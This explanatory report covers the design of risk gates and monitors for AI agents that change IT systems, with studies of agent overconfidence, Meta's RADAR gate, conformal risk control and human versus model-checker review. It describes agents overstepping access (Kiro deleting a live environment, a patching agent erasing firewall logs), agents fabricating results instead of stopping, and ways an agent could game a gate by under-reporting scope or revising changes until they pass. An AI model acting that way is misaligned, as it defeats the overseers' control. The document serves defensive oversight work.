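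A raw score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. The base odds were 1 to 5 in the training data but about 1 to 593 in reality, so the corrected odds are about 5 to 593, a probability of roughly 0.8%.

The estimates are usually distorted in other ways too, so the organisation has to compare them with what happened. An estimator is calibrated if the changes it gives a 1% chance of failure fail about 1% of the time. To test this, the hospital could check an estimator against 20,000 past laptop patches.

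| Stated chance of failure | Patches | Failures expected | Failures observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 8 | 24 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 2,000 | 20 | 22 | 1.1% |

The ranking is right, but the middle row understates the risk. With a threshold of 0.2%, the gate would let those 8,000 patches through because their stated risk was 0.1%, although their real risk was 0.3%. The hospital can correct this by replacing each stated figure with the observed one, then checking the new figures on patches it did not use for the correction. The observed rate in the first row is rough because it is based on only five failures.

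To be useful, an estimator needs discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give changes that fail higher risks than changes that succeed. An estimator that gave every patch the average risk of 0.26% would be perfectly calibrated, but all 20,000 patches would go to a reviewer. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen success. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Recalibration can correct the estimated risks, but it can't separate changes that the estimator gave the same risk.

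### Asking the agent how sure it is

Most organisations have far fewer incidents to learn from than Meta, so they may be tempted to rely on the agent's own estimate of the probability that its change will work.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. One copy of a model wrote each solution, and another copy, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance that the solution was correct.

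| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC after seeing the solution | AUROC before any work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The estimates were too high and barely separated good solutions from bad ones. Seeing the finished solution seemed to make the separation slightly worse, perhaps because plausible code is reassuring, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs lowered its estimates. For GPT-5.2 Codex, they fell about equally for good and bad solutions, and ordinary recalibration corrected the average better. For the other two models, they fell more for bad solutions, which suggests that looking for bugs added some information.

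*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated, but discrimination had improved only on simulated customer service tasks. It had not improved on the other set of tasks, which involved web research and general assistance, and some of the newest models did worse there. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90–100%, while Fable 5's confidence varied more. An organisation that changes models therefore can't reuse the correction it applied to the old model's confidence.

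Small models are attractive because they can run on a hospital's own machines, but their overconfidence is a particular worry. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on 100 command-line tasks before starting. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. On one task from a harder set, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

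It also matters when an agent is asked for its confidence. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, asked five models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Confidence at the last step separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through no measure they tried did better than 0.60. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so confidence in the first did little to predict the result. The high AUROC at the last step seems to conflict with Kaddour and colleagues' results. A likely reason is that an agent searching for a fact can tell whether it has found supporting evidence, whereas a reviewer who cannot run a program has less evidence to judge by. For a gate, these findings favour asking for the agent's confidence after it has prepared and tested the change but before it applies it.

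*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that confidence in each step is also a poor guide to the risk of the whole task. If a change has ten steps, each with a 1% chance of failing, the whole change has a 1% chance of failing when the failures always occur together, 9.6% when they are independent, and 10% when no two ever coincide. The same step estimates would be perfectly calibrated in all three cases. In the paper's experiments, agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

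Training can help. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent for stating a confidence c close to the eventual outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Under this rule, the agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% earns 0.79 on average and stating 100% earns 0.70. In a simulated household, training cut the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to below 0.12. But the agent mainly learned which tasks were hard. It remained much weaker at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, which is what the hospital needs when its agent installs similar patches a thousand times a month.

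An agent may carry on even when it recognises a problem. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.5 on 64 tasks that it could not properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 84.4% of the tasks but met the full standard in only 40.6%. That standard included stopping for the right reason and not inventing a result. This is another reason for the gate, rather than the agent, to act on the estimate.

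Most of these experiments also test predictions of whether the agent will complete its task, but a gate's threshold concerns harm. An agent told to open a firewall port may do so perfectly and still expose patients' records. The hospital should ask about the specific harm and calibrate the answers against records of that harm. Until then, it should treat a stated confidence as one input to a risk score.

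### Disagreement and unfamiliar cases

Another approach is to run the agent several times and see whether the results agree. Eight runs that propose the same firewall rule are more reassuring than eight that propose different rules. Li and colleagues tried ten measures of agreement with eight runs per task. The best were good, with AUROCs mostly between 0.75 and 0.86, but they generally did worse than the confidence stated at the end of a single run and needed eight times as many runs. On one set of expert-level exam questions, disagreement between runs did better than stated confidence.

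Different runs of the same model can also make the same mistake, and so can different models. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before work began, whether each task would succeed. The models agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. It therefore makes sense to call a reviewer when predictions differ, but agreement is a poor reason to skip review.

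Both methods can fail on a change unlike any in the record. A separate check can measure how much a change differs from past ones, using features such as the software version, the settings it touches and the machines it affects. The hospital might send a patch to a reviewer if it is farther from its nearest neighbours than 99% of past patches were from theirs. This would hold back about 1% of ordinary patches and may catch most of the unusual ones.

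Choosing which features to compare is difficult. CrowdStrike's faulty file resembled four earlier files in type and purpose, so a check on those features would have passed it, but a check for fields with values that no earlier file had used would have flagged the 21st field. Learned measures of familiarity can also go wrong. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) reports that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than their training photographs. Simple rules, such as "this setting has never changed before", are cruder but easier to check.

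### Conformal risk control

Suppose the hospital has a score that ranks patches but no reliable probabilities. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), uses past cases to choose a cut-off that keeps the average loss under a target. For a gate, it works like this:

1. Collect n past changes with known outcomes that played no part in training the score.
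2. For each one, work out the loss at a given cut-off t. A change that scores below t runs unattended, so if it failed, its full loss counts. A change that scores t or more goes to a reviewer and counts as zero.
3. Write down the largest possible loss from one change, B, and the target for the average loss per change, α.
4. Choose the highest t for which (total loss at t + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B amounts to assuming that the next change will be the worst possible failure. Its effect is large in a small sample and shrinks as the sample grows.

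The hospital's budget for tier B is $8,000 for 1,000 patches, so α is $8, and B is $20,000. Take the record of 10,000 patches with 10 failures. If k of the failures score below the cut-off, the condition is

($20,000 × k + $20,000) / 10,001 ≤ $8

This holds for k = 3 but not for k = 4, which gives about $10. The hospital therefore sets the cut-off at the fourth-lowest score among the ten failed patches. If the score is good, most of the successful patches will fall below the cut-off and can run unattended. If the score ranks patches at random, the fourth of the ten failures would fall about 36% of the way up the ranking, and reviewers would get the other 64% of patches. The target holds either way, so a poor score adds review time without reducing safety.

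With fewer than 2,499 past patches, the method lets no new patch through, even if none has failed so far, because B alone exceeds the target. Tier C has a budget of zero, so no cut-off qualifies.

The guarantee is that the expected loss from the next change is at most α. It holds even if the score isn't calibrated, provided the past and new changes are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about them. The expected loss is an average over all the sets of past cases that the hospital might have collected. With the one set it has, there is about a 1-in-20 chance that the true average loss is above $15.50 a patch, nearly twice the target. The average loss can also be low even if one type of patch fails often, as long as the others rarely do.

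Exchangeability is a strong condition for computer systems, which change all the time. Suppose one patch in 1,000 starts coming from a new supplier whose patches score low but always fail. That adds $20 to the average loss, pushing it above the $8 target. If the hospital knows how the mix of patches has changed, it can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new mix. If it doesn't, it can lower the cut-off after each failure and raise it slightly after each success. Gibbs and Candès proposed this approach for conformal prediction in 2021. It can control the long-run average loss, but it reacts only after failures happen.

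The gate also alters the data, because reviewers stop some of the high-scoring patches and nobody learns whether those would have failed. The hospital still sees failures below the cut-off, so it can discover that the cut-off is too high, but it has poor evidence for raising it. A worse problem arises if the agent can revise a rejected change until it passes. The changes just below the cut-off will then include many that passed because the score underestimated their risk, and none of the past cases were selected in that way. The hospital can reduce this problem by keeping the first version's score unless a person accepts the revision.

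### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) presented KnowNo, an early use of these ideas to control an AI system's independence. KnowNo used conformal prediction, which is closely related to conformal risk control but has a loss of 1 if the right answer is missing and 0 otherwise. For example, someone might ask a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the table. A language model lists possible plans as lettered options in a multiple-choice question, and the probability it assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that plan.

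The designer sets the confidence cut-off using held-out tasks with known answers. With 99 tasks and a target of keeping the right plan 90% of the time, the designer lists the model's confidence in the right plan for each task and takes the tenth-lowest figure as the cut-off. In a new task, the robot keeps every plan at or above the cut-off. The robot acts if one plan remains and asks a person to choose if several do. The right plan will be among those kept at least 90% of the time on average, provided that the new tasks resemble the held-out ones.

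Later work has tried to reduce needless questions. *Introspective Planning* (2024), by Liang, Zhang and Fisac, has the model consult earlier examples that explain which plans were safe and why. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026), by Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, proposes combining such methods with formal risk categories in drug manufacturing, so that an uncertain classification goes to a person even if the task is normally automatic. They say that doing this during live operation, rather than on past data, is an open problem.

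KnowNo also addresses a narrower question than the hospital does. It concerns which plan the person meant, and a plan may be dangerous even when it is the only one left. For example, "Install this patch on the pump server" is a clear instruction, but the patch could stop the pumps.

### DeepMind's cooling controller

In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. In 2018 the companies let a new version apply the settings directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how possible combinations of actions would affect energy use. It estimated its confidence in each action and discarded those with low confidence. Of the remaining actions that met the safety limits, it chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

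Besides using the confidence estimate, DeepMind's controller checked its choice against limits set by the operators, and the plant's local control system checked the instruction against its own limits. Operators could take back control at any time, and the plant could return to its ordinary rules if the AI system failed. Energy savings rose from about 12% at launch to about 30% after about nine months, as the system gathered more data. In its announcement, DeepMind did not say how often the discarded actions would have been harmful, so the savings are not evidence that the confidence estimates were calibrated.

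A system that discards uncertain actions never learns whether they would have worked. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, describes a successor that DeepMind and Google tested in two commercial buildings with Trane, a maker of cooling equipment. It measured uncertainty by how much the predictions of a group of neural networks differed. It penalised uncertain actions when the aim was to save energy, but could favour them, within the safety limits, when the aim was to learn. It cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

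That kind of exploration suits a cooling plant, where a poor setting usually wastes some electricity and the sensors detect it quickly. The hospital could experiment in a similar way when restarting test servers, but not when changing firewall rules, because those failures are serious and easy to miss.

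## Building the gate that enforces the threshold

Meta built a gate for code changes because its engineers could no longer review code as fast as it arrived. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. Changes submitted by people also roughly doubled in length. Reviewers reached a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting. Adams and colleagues describe the gate, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which approves some changes without human review and sends the rest to a person. It has released more than 331,000 changes.

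### One change's path through RADAR

Take a change that deletes code no program uses any more. An AI agent at Meta called RACER writes it by following a "runbook", a prepared prompt for one kind of job. RACER works in an isolated environment, runs its own checks and submits the change, which then has to get through six steps:

1. **Source.** RADAR establishes whether a person or a program wrote the change, and which program. A runbook qualifies only if, over the past 60 days, its changes caused no serious incidents, people rarely reversed or rejected them, and enough of them went live to make the record meaningful. Meta permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas.
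2. **Excluded areas.** Fixed rules turn away any change to open-source code, to code that falls under the US law on company accounts, or to code that needs additional reviews.
3. **Risk score.** The change's Diff Risk Score must be within the limit for that source.
4. **Review by a language model.** A model reads the code and sorts each part into known safe kinds, such as dead-code removal or added tests. Its confidence must be at least 8 out of 10, and a single warning sign, such as a logic error or a security flaw, disqualifies the change.
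5. **Daily cap.** Each runbook has a limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes a day, depending on its record.
6. **Delay.** The approved change waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

A change that fails any check goes to a human reviewer. The language model in step 4 is a model checker, an AI model that approves or blocks another system's proposed actions in place of a person. Its "8 out of 10" is a stated confidence, not an 80% chance of being right. The delay in step 6 works like level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, so it is a safeguard only if someone is on duty to object.

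The limit on the risk score depends on who or what wrote the change. These are the usual settings, which each organisation within Meta can adjust.

| Author of the change | Changes that qualify by score | Main other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Program that follows fixed rules, without AI | All | Meta vets the program once and does not review each change |
| Runbook on Meta's trusted list | Safest 50% | Clean 60-day record, daily cap, model review |
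| Other automated source that uses AI | Safest 20% | Vetting of the source, model review |
| Person | Safest 5% | Suitable role, a team on call, model review |

In the first row, Meta approves a class of changes in advance, as in ITIL's standard change. People face the strictest limit, probably because a runbook repeats one narrow job while a person might change anything. If a person's change passes, they can release it at once and have it reviewed later. RADAR waives the later review only if the change also passes a stricter set of checks.

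### Why the source's record counts

The risk score and the model checker each apply to one change at a time. A flaw in a runbook's prompt could affect thousands of changes that all look harmless, and it would show up only in the record of what happened afterwards. RADAR will therefore block a runbook with a history of reversals even if another runbook makes identical changes and passes. This is unfair if the reversals were bad luck, but it does little harm because the blocked changes go to a reviewer.

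The record also affects what a given score means. Suppose laptop patches with a risk score of 40 fail 0.3% of the time overall, but only 0.1% of the time when they come from one careful supplier. Under the hospital's threshold of 0.2%, that supplier's patches could run unattended at this score, while others would need review. The careful supplier is allowed higher scores because the same limit on the probability of harm applies to every supplier.

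Even a runbook with a good record cannot change the excluded areas. The record is less useful after somebody edits the runbook's prompt or replaces the model that follows it, because the earlier changes effectively came from a different source. A hospital that copied the idea should restart the record after either event.

### Whether every check must pass

RADAR lets a machine-written change through only if it passes every check that applies to its source. The alternative is to accept a change that passes any one of them. The two rules differ in their miss rate, which is the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that a gate lets through, and their false-block rate, which is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. Suppose a gate has three checks with independent errors, each with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 5%.

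| Rule | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10% | 5% |
| All three must pass | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Any one pass is enough | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Requiring all three checks to pass would send about 143 of the hospital's 1,000 monthly laptop patches to reviewers unnecessarily, at a cost of about $5,700. That is expensive, but the "any one" rule misses more than a quarter of the bad patches and gives an agent three chances to find a lenient check.

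The 0.1% figure is too low if the checks share a weakness. If all three miss the same 10% of bad patches, together they still miss 10%. CrowdStrike's validator had this problem because it used the same wrong count of input fields as the definition it was meant to check. RADAR's score and its model checker could both be wrong about the same misleading code. The rule on excluded areas is more independent because it depends on where the code is, not on what it appears to do.

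One organisation within Meta has relaxed the score limit for automated changes so far that it has almost no effect, and relies on the model checker instead. A change to the gate's settings can therefore nearly disable a check even though every check must still pass, so such changes belong in the top tier, like edits to the list of tiers. The hospital should also count how often each check blocks something, because a check that never does may be broken.

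A model checker is less risky when it can only add scrutiny. Cloudflare's AI reviewers flag code that departs from the company's engineering rules, and that code then needs extra manual review. If they miss a problem, the code still gets its ordinary review, whereas code with a problem that RADAR's model checker misses may get no human review.

### When a check gives no answer

A gate should not count a check as passed if it times out, lacks data or returns something unreadable. Holding the proposed change usually leaves the existing system running, so the main drawback is delay. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a similar rule in a gate for AI agents that help companies manage chains of stores. For the riskiest tasks, a separate verifier labels the result "passed", "incomplete", "failed" or "uncertain", and it may not record an uncertain result as passed.

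After its outages in late 2025, Cloudflare adopted an order of preference for what a running service does when it receives a bad configuration file. The service keeps using the last configuration that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If none is available, the service either continues with reduced functions ("fails open") or stops ("fails closed"). Cloudflare chose between these two case by case. Its bot detection now fails open, because letting some bots through is better than taking customers' websites offline.

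If the hospital's gate cannot assess a new firewall rule, the old rules stay in force. But if the firewall cannot load any rules, blocking all traffic could cut the infusion pumps off from their server, and admitting all traffic could expose patients' records. Somebody has to decide in advance whether to block or admit traffic in each part of the network.

A gate that fails closed can also block the repair of the fault that broke it. Cloudflare protects its own systems with its own products, so a large outage could lock out the engineers who had to fix it. The company built backup ways to authorise engineers to use 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026. The hospital needs a similar emergency route that only named people can use and that triggers an alert each time. The agent should have no access to this route.

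### Who sets the tier

In Pan and Hou's system, one process proposes an action, another may review it, and a gateway carries it out. An "orchestrator" assigns each task to one of three levels of scrutiny. The level can rise during the work, for example if a task meant to read data starts writing it. Only the orchestrator can lower the level, and the agent doing the work cannot certify that the risk has gone. This asymmetry makes sense because mistakenly lowering the level could let a serious failure through, which is worse than an unnecessary review. The system sent 55% of tasks through the lightest level and 15% through the fullest. It was as safe as applying full scrutiny to everything, and its AI models cost 58% less to run.

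The orchestrator uses a risk score:

R = 0.35a + 0.25b + 0.25c + 0.15d

Here a is the severity of the operation (0 for reading, 0.7 for writing in bulk), b is the number of objects affected, scaled from 0 to 1, c is 1 if the task crosses an organisational boundary, and d is the recent failure rate of similar tasks. Suppose an agent rewrites the schedules of every store in several brands, with a = 0.7, b = 1, c = 1 and d = 0.1. The score is 0.76, well above the 0.60 limit for the middle level.

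But the published rule assigns the middle level to any task that scores at most 0.60 *or* writes data, so the bulk rewrite would start there despite its score. The "or" is probably a mistake, since Pan and Hou intend the fullest level for bulk changes, and later checks could still raise the level. Such mistakes are easy to make in a tier rule, and trying the rule on the worst imaginable changes is an easy way to find them.

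The gate's inputs also need protection from the agent. If the agent reports how many objects a change affects, it can lower the change's risk tier by giving too low a number. The gate should count the objects from the command and from an inventory that the agent cannot edit.

### Staged rollout and rollback

A gate can also reduce the harm from bad changes it misses. In the formula for harm, H = h × n × t + F, staged rollout (applying a change to a small part of a system first) reduces n, the number of machines affected. Rollback (restoring the earlier state if the change fails) reduces t, the hours until repair. Neither reduces F, the loss that repair cannot undo.

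The bad setting in the earlier example costs $25 an hour on each of 400 terminals. If it reaches all of them and staff take ten hours to repair it, the loss is $100,000, in tier B. If the gate applies it to only 20 terminals and reverses it within an hour, the loss is $500, in tier A. If a perfect reviewer costs $40, this smaller loss raises the threshold from 0.04% to 8%.

The lower loss depends on a health check that notices the fault. If the health check notices 90% of bad settings and the rest spread to every terminal, the average loss from a bad setting is

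0.9 × $500 + 0.1 × $100,000 = $10,450

and the threshold is only about 0.38%. The worst credible loss is still $100,000, so the change stays in tier B. To move it to tier A, the hospital would have to show that the health check detects every credible way in which this setting could fail, and that the rollback works without the agent's help.

A small first stage limits the damage but may not reveal the fault. If the novel laptop patch clashes with a setting on 10% of machines, a trial on five laptops has only a 41% chance of producing a failure. With 49 laptops, the chance is over 99%. The hospital could start with five in case the fault is widespread, then expand to 49 before it trusts the result. The trial should include each kind of laptop and last long enough for slow faults to appear.

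Staging need not be slow. Cloudflare releases changes to the service that runs customers' programs in waves, starting with non-paying customers, and it started more than 50 such releases in one week. Testing on these customers may be a fair exchange for a free service, but that reasoning would not justify a hospital testing changes first on the ward that complains least.

Work on safer releases needs the same caution. Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage on 20 February 2026 to a change that automated the removal of customers' blocks of internet addresses, previously a manual job. The change was part of a programme to replace risky manual work with safe, automated procedures.

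Some changes cannot be rolled back, such as disclosing a patient record or delivering a drug dose through a pump. Restoring a deleted database from last night's backup loses everything staff have entered since. A change can also disable the machine needed to reverse it, as CrowdStrike's file did. The gate can sometimes substitute a reversible action, such as moving files to a holding area for 30 days when an agent asks to delete them. If no substitute exists, the change should stay in its original tier, even if the hospital carefully rolls it out in stages.

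### Physical plant

In a factory or waterworks, restoring the earlier settings may not undo the effects of a change. For example, closing a valve does not separate chemicals that have already mixed. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, covers AI in the programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of this equipment unless a person is involved, both for safety and because AI systems may respond too slowly. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

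CISA distinguishes between passive AI systems, which only make recommendations, and active ones, which adjust the controls directly. Operators can put a passive system's recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for changes. With an active system, a problem can grow before anyone notices, so CISA recommends points at which a person must step in, triggered by safety limits, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state. For example, a controller might adjust a boiler's temperature within a narrow band but have to wait for an operator if two thermometers disagree.

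The guidance also tells operators to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control if the AI system's performance or safety drops too low. This is usually better than stopping, because a furnace or a pump may need continuous control. DeepMind's cooling controller could likewise return to the plant's ordinary rules. Manual control works as a fallback only if operators can still do the job. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI erodes their skills, so plants that count on manual control should have their staff practise it.

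CISA leaves operators to set the thresholds themselves, which is reasonable for guidance that covers both dams and traffic signals, but this is the hardest part of the work. It is more specific about network design, and advises the plant to send data out to the AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back in. The hospital could do the same with its infusion pumps by sending the pump server's logs to the agent. The agent would propose patches but have no route to the server until a person approved a patch and opened a connection for it.

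### The Kiro interruption

Not giving an agent a connection stops it more reliably than instructing it to ask first. In mid-December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which had more access than anyone intended, was involved in an interruption at AWS. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times, according to GeekWire's summary, that engineers had let Kiro make changes to an AWS system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also told the newspaper that this was the second recent disruption to involve Amazon's AI tools, and a senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

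Amazon replied that the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It said no customers had inquired about it. Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also called the claim that a second outage hit AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

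The accounts disagree about blame and seriousness, but they are compatible on the point that matters for a gate, which is that Kiro could delete a live environment because the access rights allowed it. Amazon is right that excessive permissions are dangerous with any tool. But an agent looking for a way to fix a fault may, on its first day, try a permission that an engineer might have held for years without thinking of using. Giving an agent an engineer's access rights can therefore cause an outage through an old mistake in those rights that had been harmless. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

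Amazon gave a similar explanation a few weeks later, after its retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week in March (Fortune, 2026). It said that only one involved AI, and that the cause was a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. According to a later Fortune article, internal documents had at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but the reference was removed before the meeting to discuss them. Whichever version is right, a limit on how far one team's mistake could spread would have reduced the damage.

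### Turning a written scope into access rights

The hospital should begin by writing down the agent's authorised scope, meaning which objects it may change and how. It then has to give the agent matching access rights. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, shows what can happen if the rights are too broad. In its example, an organisation gives a patching agent permission to write anywhere in its file system. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a security patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting the evidence in the logs.

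The patch itself was fine, so a better estimate of its risk would not have helped. Narrower rights for the agent would have protected the logs, and so would checking each action against the permissions of the user who started the task, as Pan and Hou's gateway does. The Australian guidance also warns against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

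The agent also needs its own account. If it uses an engineer's account, it has all the engineer's permissions, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them acted. RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026) describes AWS access rules that distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents in December 2026.

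Narrow permissions may not slow an agent much. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9% of one agent's actions only read data, so a gate on the rest would not delay most of its work. That agent diagnoses faults, and one that installs patches will write data more often. Reading is not always harmless, especially in a hospital, so an agent's permissions should also specify which records it may see.

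It is safest for the gate to hold the credentials needed to make changes. The hospital's agent could read what it needs and submit requests, but could not install a patch itself. After approving a patch, the gate would issue a credential that works only for that patch on the chosen laptops and expires within minutes. It should also record a digital fingerprint of the approved file and refuse any file that does not match, so nobody can swap the patch after approval. RADAR takes a similar precaution with code that people write by considering only the latest published version.

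For a laptop patch in tier B, the hospital's gate might then work as follows.

| Check | Condition for passing | If it fails or gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and scope | The request comes from the agent's own account, and the laptop is in its scope | Refuse and alert a person |
| Tier | The inventory and the ledger both put the patch in tier B | Use the higher tier, or tier D if the tier is unknown |
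| Risk | The estimate is below 0.126%, and its upper end is below 0.2% | Send to a reviewer |
| Monthly budget | The running total stays within $8,000 | Send to a reviewer |
| Unconfirmed patches | Fewer than 50, including this one | Wait for confirmations |
| First stage | Five laptops still work after a day | Restore the five and stop |

The gate should include the reason whenever it sends a patch to a reviewer. A patch from an unfamiliar supplier needs close inspection, while a familiar patch that arrived after the month's budget ran out may need very little.

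## Who approves what the threshold holds back

Holding a change back prevents harm only if the reviewer, whether a person or a model checker, can tell a bad change from a good one. Most of the evidence on how well people and model checkers do this comes from coding agents, whose users may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day.

### Approval fatigue

People who have approved many harmless requests tend to stop reading new ones. This habit, known as approval fatigue, is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier findings that few people pay attention to permission screens when installing software, and that people accept consent dialogs out of habit if they look like familiar boilerplate.

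In manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before most commands and file edits. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for a whole task.

Most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The contrast with plans is more suggestive of it. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, while a prompt shows one command in the middle of other work. But users also reject plans to improve them, since the menu offers "keep planning" and lets them say what to change. Some of the 39% of plans rejected were therefore sent back for revision, not because the user had spotted a danger.

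Users also can't always judge a command from the approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The burden of reviewing actions contributed to 105 of the 290 user reports in that study. In 80 of them, users had let actions run without a prompt.

Many people turn the prompts off, so for them the alternative to a model checker is often no check. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's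 internal users allowed every command beginning with "python".

Fatigue also means that more review can make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found by modelling a reviewer who tires. Suppose 50 of the hospital's laptop patches each have a 1% chance of failure, and another 350 each have a 0.1% chance. A reviewer who sees only the 50 and catches half of the bad ones prevents an average of 0.25 failures. If seeing all 400 lowers the catch rate to 20%, the reviewer does eight times as many reviews but prevents an average of only 0.17 failures.

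### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic has measured how often people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The command appeared only in the displayed text, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its model checker, which is part of a setting called auto mode.

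The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the checker blocked 89%. Anthropic's published totals also show how much their blocks overlapped.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having these testers review the commands that the checker let through would have stopped only six more. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the checker blocked, but only 5% of those that it missed. The commands that the checker missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so an organisation can't multiply the two miss rates to estimate how many commands would get past both.

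Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, though Anthropic does not report whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Because researchers know the right answer in a test environment, it works well for studying what people do when they have little reason to expect danger, but it can't show how carefully engineers examine changes to systems they run themselves. The testers had no data to lose, no colleagues to answer to, and none of the local knowledge that might make a command look odd. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for a hospital engineer who reviews ten pump patches a month with time set aside for each, though it is more useful as a warning about an engineer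 who gets fifty prompts in an afternoon.

The study also counted only dangerous commands, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% means little unless we also know how often the checker blocks safe commands.

Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the answer, also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These users were working on their own projects, so the objection to the test environment applies less here. But they chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

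### When people review better

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task.

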